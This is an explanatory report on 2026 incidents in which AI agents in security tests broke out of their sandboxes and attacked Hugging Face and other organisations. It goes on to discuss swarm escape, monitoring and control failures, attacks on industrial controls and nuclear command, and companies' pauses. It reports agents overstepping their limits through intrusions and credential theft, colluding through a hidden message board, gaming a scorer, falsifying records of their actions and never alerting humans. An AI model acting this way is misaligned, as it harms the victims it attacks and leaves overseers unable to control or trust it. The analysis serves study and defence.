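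On 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the store as a message board, but the team on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store out of service. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the store. The company rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. The rebuild erased the messages, but the managers in charge did not realise how important the message board was.

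### Five days in July

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

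The agent that had started the board passed its notes to another with a much larger computing allowance, which handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents agreed on signals such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid spoiling each other's experiments, but they still interfered with each other.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in the company's software to get into its servers. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction,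 which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of roughly 160 an hour.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process probably ended their runs. Activity had already fallen by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The company announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

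OpenAI didn't yet know of its agents' role either. The agents had meanwhile turned back to the company's own research systems and gained administrator control of a group of computers there. That set off an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they were already cancelled.

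### An attack that gained nothing

The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of starting their message board. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that a scorer would check their records and disqualify any agent that hadn't obtained its flag the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the ones they calculated.

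Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents wrote down as they joined the attack in its busiest hour. Information about the scorer or access to it was mentioned by 97 agents, finding solutions or other agents' records by 89, and a general interest in shared access and credentials by 66. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators had no time to check the classification closely, but the first figure is so high that moderate errors would hardly change the finding that most agents mentioned the scorer.

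None of this suggests hostility to people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). That is little comfort, because these agents acquired access, credentials and allies just to pass a test, and the argument about subgoals never depended on hostility.

The case also gives the critics some support, because the agents' goal stayed narrow. The agent that had handed out the most assignments seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once others reported no connection to the test. A system that sought power without limit would have wanted the access whether or not it helped with the test. Several agents also risked or ended their own runs so that the others could learn something, whereas the usual version of the subgoal argument predicts that agents will protect themselves.

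It is unknown whether the agents would have done anything worse, because the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. The records include some examples of restraint. One agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would manipulate a real person. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, but many wrote that it was outside their task and carried on anyway.

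No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. This weakens one of the critics' better arguments, that large plots leak. If 700 people each independently had a 1% chance of reporting a plan, at least one almost certainly would, but copies of the same model don't decide independently. Some agents wrote that they had nobody to tell. Developers could at least give them a way to report misconduct, though it isn't clear that many would use it.

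The investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise it. They warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Their account of what happened is more reliable than their account of why it happened, because they could check events against the messages and Hugging Face's experience.

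### Anthropic finds three more

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review the logs of its own security tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic began on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day, it had identified three outside organisations that its models had broken into. PBS names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and dates the earliest incidents to April.

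These cases were simpler than OpenAI's. *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that a "configuration error" had left the models with open access to the internet, so they had no barrier to get past. They had been instructed to attack machines in a fictional scenario, and they used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Each case involved a single agent. Two of the three companies had not noticed the breach, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

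| Systems entered | Who noticed | How long it took | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About two days | Agents took private data, code and credentials |
| OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI | 54 days from the first internet access to the alert that led it to stop the tests | Agents gained administrator control of a research cluster |
| Three organisations that Anthropic's models entered | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | Up to about three months | Models gained unauthorised access |

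The victim with good monitoring noticed fastest, and the two developers were slow to notice what their own agents were doing. AISI did better in its exercise with live internet access, but three days still passed before anyone looked.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The July incident was therefore not isolated, but we can't tell from this count how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many runs went well or how many incidents remain undiscovered.

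### Test scores and defended networks

A low score on a test like ExploitGym is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Agents that could not pass the test were still able to break into a real company. Each ExploitGym task permits one way in, and sometimes that way doesn't work. A company has many machines, programs and passwords, and an intruder needs only some combination of them to fail.

Scores can also overstate what agents can do, because a simulated network may have no staff watching it and nobody cancels the intruder's passwords halfway through. Hugging Face had both defences and used them. Its experience is better evidence than any simulation of what agents can do to a defended company, though it is only one company, and its business of processing strangers' files leaves it unusually exposed.

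The test conditions also made misbehaviour much more likely than in ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests that most of the danger in July came from running persistent models without their normal protections.

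### Could the agents have survived on their own?

The agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout and stopped when their runs ended. To survive outside OpenAI's control, a system would have to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to other machines, find enough specialised chips to run them, and keep stealing or paying for electricity and computing time without being traced. The agents in July did not need to do any of this, so their success at breaking in is poor evidence that they could have kept running without OpenAI's computers.

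OpenAI still had trouble switching the models off. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported the whole family of experimental models shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version that it had missed. A ​running copy would be harder to find on computers the company didn't control.

On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator control. A collective can thus continue a project even though none of its members runs for more than a few days. OpenAI could end this project by rebuilding its systems, because the leftover material was mostly on machines that it owned or could get cleaned up.

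All the known damage was to data, software and access to computers. One agent held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, writing that this would pose serious ethical risks. Even if it had gone ahead, it would have caused an outage at a technology company. Physical destruction would require control of industrial equipment, which has different defences from a website's servers.

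### Amodei's warning about the internet

In September 2026 Dario Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same flaws could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that in 6 to 12 months (about March to September 2027) such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" and hold it through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

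AgenPress' *L'Intelligenza Artificiale potrebbe controllare Internet in 6-12 mesi* (2026) treats the warning as a risk scenario and not a firm prediction, which is fair because the warning described what a swarm might be able to do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he agreed about the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He was agreeing about what companies should do, which a person can support without accepting the 6-12 month timeline.

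The warning's claim about spreading is plausible. Quite simple programs have hijacked large numbers of computers before, and a swarm that could write new attacks as defenders fixed the old flaws would be much harder to stop. It could also grow much faster than an army of robots, because copying software takes seconds and building robot factories would take years.

"The entire internet" is a much stronger claim. The internet is many networks with different owners, equipment and software, and a flaw that opens one company's servers usually won't open another's. The agents in July took days to get deep into one company, and lost their access when it cancelled their credentials. Agents would have to be far better than that to control every network at once against thousands of security teams, many of which would have AI of their own.

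Hijacked computers would also be of limited use for running the AI itself. If a model's weights fill a terabyte of memory, holding one copy would take more than 60 ordinary laptops with 16 gigabytes each, and the slow home connections between them would make it almost useless. A botnet can carry out a model's orders, but the model itself needs powerful chips in a data centre. Defenders could therefore look for it in data centres instead of across the whole internet. This protection would weaken if capable models became small enough to run on household machines.

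At hundreds of billions of dollars, it would be one of the most expensive crimes in history, and outages at hospitals or power companies could kill people. The cost would still be less than 1% of the world's annual output, and the harm would be very far from extinction. The warning supports the case for better safeguards much more than it supports a doomsday scenario, unless the swarm could use the computers it controls to acquire something more.

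### Why several barriers can fail together

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before using it, but it still failed. The company mainly concluded that no single control is reliable and that developers need several independent ones. Using several controls is sensible, but swarms make this less effective than it sounds.

Take a barrier that fails in one attempt out of 10,000, and let 20,000 agents try it once each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

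$$1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

If there were a second, equally good barrier behind the first and every agent had to get past both by itself, the chance that any would succeed would be only about 0.02%. But if the first agent to get past the first barrier tells all the others how it did so, 20,000 agents can try the second, and the chance that both barriers fail is about $0.865^2$, or 75%. These numbers are invented, but a discovery did spread this way in July, when what one agent had found was soon available to hundreds. Keeping agents from communicating is therefore as important as keeping them off the internet. A second barrier mainly delays the agents, which is useful only if somebody is watching.

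In July hardly anyone was monitoring the tests. OpenAI has programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the company made the claim after studying the incident and improving its monitoring to catch this kind of behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the system would catch something new.

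People saw the warnings in May and June and did not act on them, which is the main point of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Better alarms would therefore not have been enough. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is a big improvement on several weeks, but agents working at the average pace recorded at Hugging Face would still take about 80 actions in that time. This is a good reason for OpenAI's plan to let software shut down the worst cases automatically.

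Monitoring also depends on honest records. The investigators found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts they studied had falsified some record of their own actions. These cases were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. The agents showed no sign of falsifying their written reasoning, so the investigators could learn a lot from it. Developers can't be sure that future models will reason as openly.

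Hugging Face's monitoring worked better. The company used AI to pick out suspicious signals and to analyse the attack in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a model that anyone can download. Filters that delay defenders in an emergency cause harm, which developers could reduce by approving security teams in advance.

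Credentials played a part in both the attack and the defence. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for its software store, which let them write where other agents could read. Hugging Face users had left working credentials in public. Cancelling credentials shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving each program as little access as possible, with credentials that soon expire. This advice is old, and it works whether the intruder is a person or an AI.

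### How one company's report exposed the others

Hugging Face's decision to disclose the break-in did more than any of the developers' own safeguards to bring these cases to light. Its announcement on 16 July gave OpenAI something to compare with its own alert three days later. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search its logs, and on 27 July Anthropic notified the organisations whose systems its models had entered. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, those organisations might still not know about the intrusions.

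Every step in the chain relied on goodwill. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to the police, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A victim with a worse relationship with the developer, or more to lose from publicity, might have acted differently.

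One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". It was a major warning, but it probably won't be the last, since METR's list already contains dozens of lesser incidents and more are likely. Whether anyone learns from them depends on who is allowed to investigate.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and examine their training data. The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of that. OpenAI set the period, could remove confidential details from the report, and kept the effectiveness of its safeguards out of scope. The investigators took no payment, but they could not run the experimental model. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and after the planned two days they could draw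 no confident conclusions. When they asked for more, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, but a less willing company could have ended the inquiry after the first visit.

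## Power plants, weapons and nuclear command

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took data and passwords but damaged no machinery. A botnet of the kind Amodei fears could go further. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* mentions attacks on electrical grids, water systems, transport and banks.

The barriers between a computer network and a power station's machines determine whether an intruder on the network can wreck the station. They are much stronger than the barriers around a website, and those around nuclear weapons are probably stronger still. But engineers designed these barriers to stop intruders, and power companies and armed forces are now installing AI inside them.

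### From an office network to a valve

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and valves. In a boiler, for example, a sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, a small, sturdy computer that runs the same short program many times a second. If the pressure is too high, the controller opens a valve. Operators watch the readings on a screen and can change the target pressure.

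A plant's email and accounts usually run on a separate network from its control systems. Someone who steals an office password therefore still has to reach the control network, identify the right controller, work out what it does, and send it a command that causes damage. An air gap removes the network route between the two. Many plants separate them less completely because managers want production figures in the office. A good compromise is a one-way link, whose hardware can send data out of the plant but not in.

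A harmful command can still fail, because some safety devices don't take commands. In a relief valve, a spring holds a lid shut with a force $F$ while steam pushes on the lid's area $A$ from below. The valve opens when the pressure exceeds

$$p = \frac{F}{A}$$

If a spring holds a boiler's safety valve shut with a force of 1,000 newtons over an area of ten square centimetres, the valve opens at about ten times atmospheric pressure, whatever the control room's screens show. An intruder would have to go to the boiler to change the spring.

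Many plants also have safety controllers, separate computers that shut equipment down when a reading is dangerous. They can handle more complicated dangers than a spring, but an intruder may be able to reprogram them. In 2017 hackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and the attack was discovered only because the controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant.

### Two attacks that reached the machines

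Stuxnet is still the best example of software destroying machinery. It targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed. Once inside, the worm spread between Windows computers, but it acted only when it found controllers of a particular make attached to motors running at particular speeds. It then recorded the normal readings, changed the speed of the centrifuges, and played the recording back to the operators.

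Inspectors' reports suggest that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. It did so within months and went on enriching uranium. Most experts attribute the Stuxnet worm to the United States and Israel. Developing it required years of work, detailed knowledge of the plant and reportedly a set of similar centrifuges to practise on.

An attack on Ukraine's electricity grid needed less preparation and did less lasting damage. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies. They had entered the companies' office networks at least six months earlier through emails carrying malware, then collected the passwords staff used to log in to the control systems remotely. During the attack, they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at around 30 substations. They also disabled equipment so the companies could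 not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

In both cases, the attackers spent much of their effort learning how particular sites operated. AI could shorten that work considerably, since reading manuals, sorting passwords and writing code for a controller are done at a computer. It could not as easily replace the practice centrifuges. Plants also differ from one another, so an attack that works on one won't necessarily work on the next. This protection is weaker where many plants use the same controllers and get updates from the same supplier.

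Ukraine's quick recovery is a poor guide to a much larger attack. If a company had ten crews that could each restore one substation an hour, they would need three hours to restore 30 substations, but 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, to restore 3,000. An attacker who destroyed large transformers instead of switching them off would cause a far longer blackout, because replacements can take more than a year to arrive. Many people would die, but the blackout would also stop data centres and the factories that supply them, so an AI that still needed them would harm itself.

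### Cooling Tower

AISI has tested whether AI models can attack industrial controls on their own, using a simulated seven-step attack called Cooling Tower. It also simulates a 32-step attack on an office network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours.

| Model | Office network completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
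| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through before reaching the industrial controls, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and so did GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Their failures therefore hardly tested whether they could handle unfamiliar industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version of Mythos Preview finished the exercise in May, so the April result was not a lasting limit.

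The number of steps is a bad guide to difficulty. If all the steps in an exercise were equally hard and independent of one another, the later model's results would imply success rates of

$$0.3^{1/7} \approx 84\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.6^{1/32} \approx 98\%$$

per step in Cooling Tower and the office network respectively. Ten attempts are also very few. A model that succeeds in three of them might have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

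AISI made the tests easier in other ways. The simulated networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the models started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real plant may have relief valves, staff who notice strange noises, and a network the attacker must first break into. The results show that AI can carry out a chain of steps against industrial controls, but not that it could damage a defended power station.

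Models have improved since May. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra completed 86 of 226 tasks on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The published results do not include a test on industrial controls.

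Astra was no better than its predecessor at evading detection, with a success rate of 52% against 51%, but greater speed could make up for a lack of stealth. The hackers in Ukraine had to stay hidden for six months. If an intruder has a 95% chance of escaping notice in any one week, its chance of lasting 26 weeks is only about 26%. An AI that could do the same preparation in two weeks would have a 90% chance of staying hidden, and defenders who rely on eventually noticing an intruder would have much less time.

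### AI that operators install themselves

A power company may give AI access to its machinery without any attack. In December 2025, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its partners in six other countries published advice on how to do this safely. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists uses at each level of a plant:

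| Part of the plant | Established or possible use of AI |
|---|---|
| Sensors and motors | Supply the data that train models |
| Controllers | Detect faults, balance loads, keep equipment in a safe state |
| Control-room systems | Warn operators about early signs of failure |
| Site-wide systems | Predict maintenance needs, advise operators |
| Business networks | Analyse plant data, improve procedures |

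The models near the machinery are mostly small programs that make one kind of prediction, while language models and agents typically stay on the business side. But the list mixes existing uses with potential ones and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how much AI operators already use. Some suppliers now build AI into control equipment, which is a clearer sign of change, and some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. A company could therefore weaken the separation between its control systems and outside networks just by replacing an old device.

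The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They recommend sending data out of the plant without giving the AI lasting access to the plant, limiting AI control of equipment unless a person is involved, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also want operators to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. These checks help against deception as well as error. At Natanz, a vibration sensor independent of the infected system might have exposed Stuxnet while the screens still showed normal speeds.

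None of this is compulsory, and some of it will be hard to sustain. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Ukraine restored its power within hours because crews knew what to do at a substation. A company that wants the same protection has to keep paying staff to practise, even though the expense will look wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong.

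Human approval can also become a formality. An operator who has accepted 5,000 good recommendations in a row is unlikely to check the next one carefully. A one-way link would not help, because the AI could put bad advice on an office screen without sending anything into the plant, and an operator who trusted the advice would follow it.

### From a warning to a launch

Nuclear command has the same weakness, with far less time to correct a mistake. The details differ between countries and are partly secret, but the American procedure runs roughly as follows:

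1. Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and radars on the ground pick up the missiles some minutes later.
2. Officers judge whether the warning is real, who launched the missiles and where they are heading.
3. Advisers brief the president and present the options.
4. The president chooses one and uses a code to prove who is giving the order.
5. Launch crews check the order against codes of their own, and more than one person has to act before a missile can leave.

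A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take half that or less. After the warning and assessment, the president might have under ten minutes to decide how to respond.

An AI could influence the first three stages without being connected to the launch system. It could classify a satellite signal, summarise intelligence about an enemy's intentions or draft the list of options. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), defence ministries are already exploring such uses, from finding patterns in intelligence to planning for emergencies.

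RAND judges that launch safeguards currently rule out AI-caused nuclear use, but governments could change that by bringing AI into launch decisions. RAND's judgement is also hard for outsiders to check, because governments don't publish the results of tests on their launch systems. By contrast, the details of how Hugging Face's defences failed are public, so anyone can learn from them.

Khlaaf's point about air gaps is a strong argument against the idea that an AI could hack its way to a launch. It doesn't address the danger of bad advice, because briefings are supposed to reach the president. Lin's view that the material danger lies in the weapons is right about the source of the destruction. It also supports keeping fewer warheads ready to launch at short notice, a sensible policy that would reduce the harm from a mistaken warning whether or not AI had caused it. But the total danger also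 depends on how often such warnings occur and how leaders respond, and AI could affect both.

### Why two sensors are better than one AI

False warnings have happened without AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more than five. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

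An alarm like that is far more likely to be false than real, because real attacks are so rare. Take some invented numbers. The satellites give one false alarm a year, and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and always sets them off. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 1} \approx 0.1\%$$

Now add radar, which works differently and wrongly confirms only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to

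$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.001} = 50\%$$

which is much more informative, though still a terrible basis for launching anything.

If a single AI system instead interprets both sets of data, and repeats a third of its satellite mistakes when it reads the radar, the chance that a confirmed attack is real falls to about 0.3%. The president would still hear that two sensors agreed. Independent sensors protect people only if their data is interpreted independently too, so at least one source should reach the officers without passing through the same model as the others.

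AI could also give the president more time to decide. If the officers would otherwise need eight of ten minutes to analyse a warning, and AI cut that to four, the president would have six minutes to think instead of two. That is a reason not to reject every use of AI in warning systems. But the gain disappears if an adversary's missiles are also faster, or if commanders use the saved time to launch sooner.

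### Twenty-one simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers in games loosely based on the cold war. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

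Payne's percentages correspond to these counts, out of 14 appearances for each model (12 against rivals and both sides of the game against itself):

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Tactical nuclear weapons are the smaller kind, for use against military forces. The models crossed the threshold of using them in 32 of 42 appearances, so at least 16 of the 21 games involved nuclear use. In 95% of games both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, which don't involve firing a weapon.

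All-out war was rare, and two of the three cases came from the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised both choices to all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The accidents would have mattered less if GPT-5.2 had not already escalated so far, and the same is probably true of accidents in real crises.

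Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. In one game it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then struck just before the end, describing its attack as "strictly limited". But Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

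The models also never chose any of the eight options that were concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. In the most dangerous real crisis, by contrast, both sides made concessions. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

A game like this is weak evidence about what states would do. The models had no real cities to lose, and no generals who might refuse an order or allies urging them to stop. They may have treated the exercise as a game to win, since almost every match ended with one side knocked out. The study covered only 21 games, and none of its three models is among the strongest of late 2026. People have also played such games aggressively, so the models' results should be compared with those of human players. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language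 models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

The games are better evidence about the advice a leader might get. An AI adviser that never suggests a concession and recommends more violence as a deadline approaches would be dangerous when a leader has ten minutes to decide. A government could test for this before using a model by giving it the same crisis with and without a deadline and comparing its recommendations. It would need to repeat the test after every update, as AISI's experience with two versions of Mythos Preview shows.

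### A promise about human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The statement with China was valuable because two rivals publicly accepted the same principle, and a later government that abandoned it would have to explain why.

The agreement is still only a political statement, not a treaty, and it has no inspections. Biden left office two months later, and Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not a party to it. More importantly, it leaves "human control" undefined. A president with three minutes to approve an AI's recommendation, based on an AI's reading of the sensors, could satisfy the wording while having very little control over the decision.

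A more useful promise would cover the stages before the decision to launch. Governments could agree to keep one source of warning free of AI, to tell leaders which parts of a briefing came from a model, and to avoid policies that require launching before the first missile lands. Outsiders couldn't easily check the first two, but they could see some signs of the third, such as weapons that can survive an attack and so don't have to be launched at once.

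### Armed drones

With drones, governments have already chosen to connect software to weapons. In Ukraine, a pilot usually flies a small attack drone by video link. Jamming often cuts the link near the target, so some drones carry software that keeps following a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last few hundred metres alone. Israel's Harpy, a much older weapon, is more autonomous. It searches an area for enemy radar and dives on what it finds, without anyone choosing that particular radar.

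Militaries want autonomous drones because a drone that needs no radio link is hard to jam, but without that link a person can't call it off. Some drones in Ukraine trail a long optical fibre instead, which resists jamming and keeps the pilot in control but limits how far they can fly. Autonomy is likely to become cheaper than fibre as software improves.

Drones challenge the claim that AI has no physical reach much more directly than humanoid robots do, because armies already buy them in very large numbers. They are still far from the machines that hunt survivors in *AI 2027*. A typical small drone flies for less than an hour, and someone has to charge it, fit the explosive and take it within range. This manual work is also a safeguard, because if an army keeps explosives apart from its drones until soldiers need them, the stored drones would be unarmed when a malicious software update reached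 them. Automated launch stations that store armed drones for weeks would remove that protection, so they deserve more attention from regulators than further improvements in target recognition.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. The talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block a text that most others support. Verification is even harder. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and the owner can change it after the inspector leaves. Limits on range, flight time and the storage of armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on autonomy, because they depend on battery size and where warheads are kept, which a software update can't change.

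## The pauses, audits and laws of 2026

An AI company can stop its own work in an afternoon, while governments take years to negotiate limits on weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. These pauses are the best evidence so far on whether people will hold back an AI system when warnings appear. They lasted only days or weeks and mostly affected research. Each company decided for itself when to resume, and hardly any law yet gives that decision to someone else.

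### What stopped, and for how long

Anthropic had weakened its own commitment before the trouble began. Its safety policy used to promise a pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped that promise in February and will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible, since a careful company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But leads are smallest when competition is fiercest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety.

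| Period in 2026 | What the company stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | OpenAI: staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Limited access returned, with new tests and monitoring |
| From late July | OpenAI: research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Work resumed one project at a time |
| From 23 July | Anthropic: hacking tests and its riskier training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
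| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Training resumed after a security overhaul |
| Late September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release |

OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).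 OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the pause.

In September OpenAI began a broader but shorter pause, halting frontier model training for 11 days. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. According to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. This was two months after the Hugging Face break-in and a month after OpenAI had announced stronger isolation. The company fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security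 overhaul* (2026) reports that it disclosed this only on 23 October. Outsiders therefore could not question the decision until training had been running for three weeks.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Programmers had corrected the error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. OpenAI's defenses therefore had a flaw that it could not have fixed by taking more care with its own code.

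The pause was clearly useful, since the company found and repaired real weaknesses in 11 days. The lost time itself mattered much less. Suppose the length of task that a company's models can handle doubles every four months, close to a rate that AISI reported in May. The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days together, and even a complete halt of that length would have forgone an improvement of only

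$$2^{25/122} - 1 \approx 15\%$$

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company will give something up. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI lost a product because of a test result, but it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and none of the pauses removed a service customers were already using.

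### Evidence before a restart

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead in a particular setting. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Work does not start without a safety case, so nobody has to prove that the work is dangerous in order to block it.

For a training run, the main claim might be that its agents cannot do serious harm outside the company. The developer would break this into smaller claims:

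- Agents cannot reach the internet or one another.
- If some do, monitors will raise an alarm before they cause harm.
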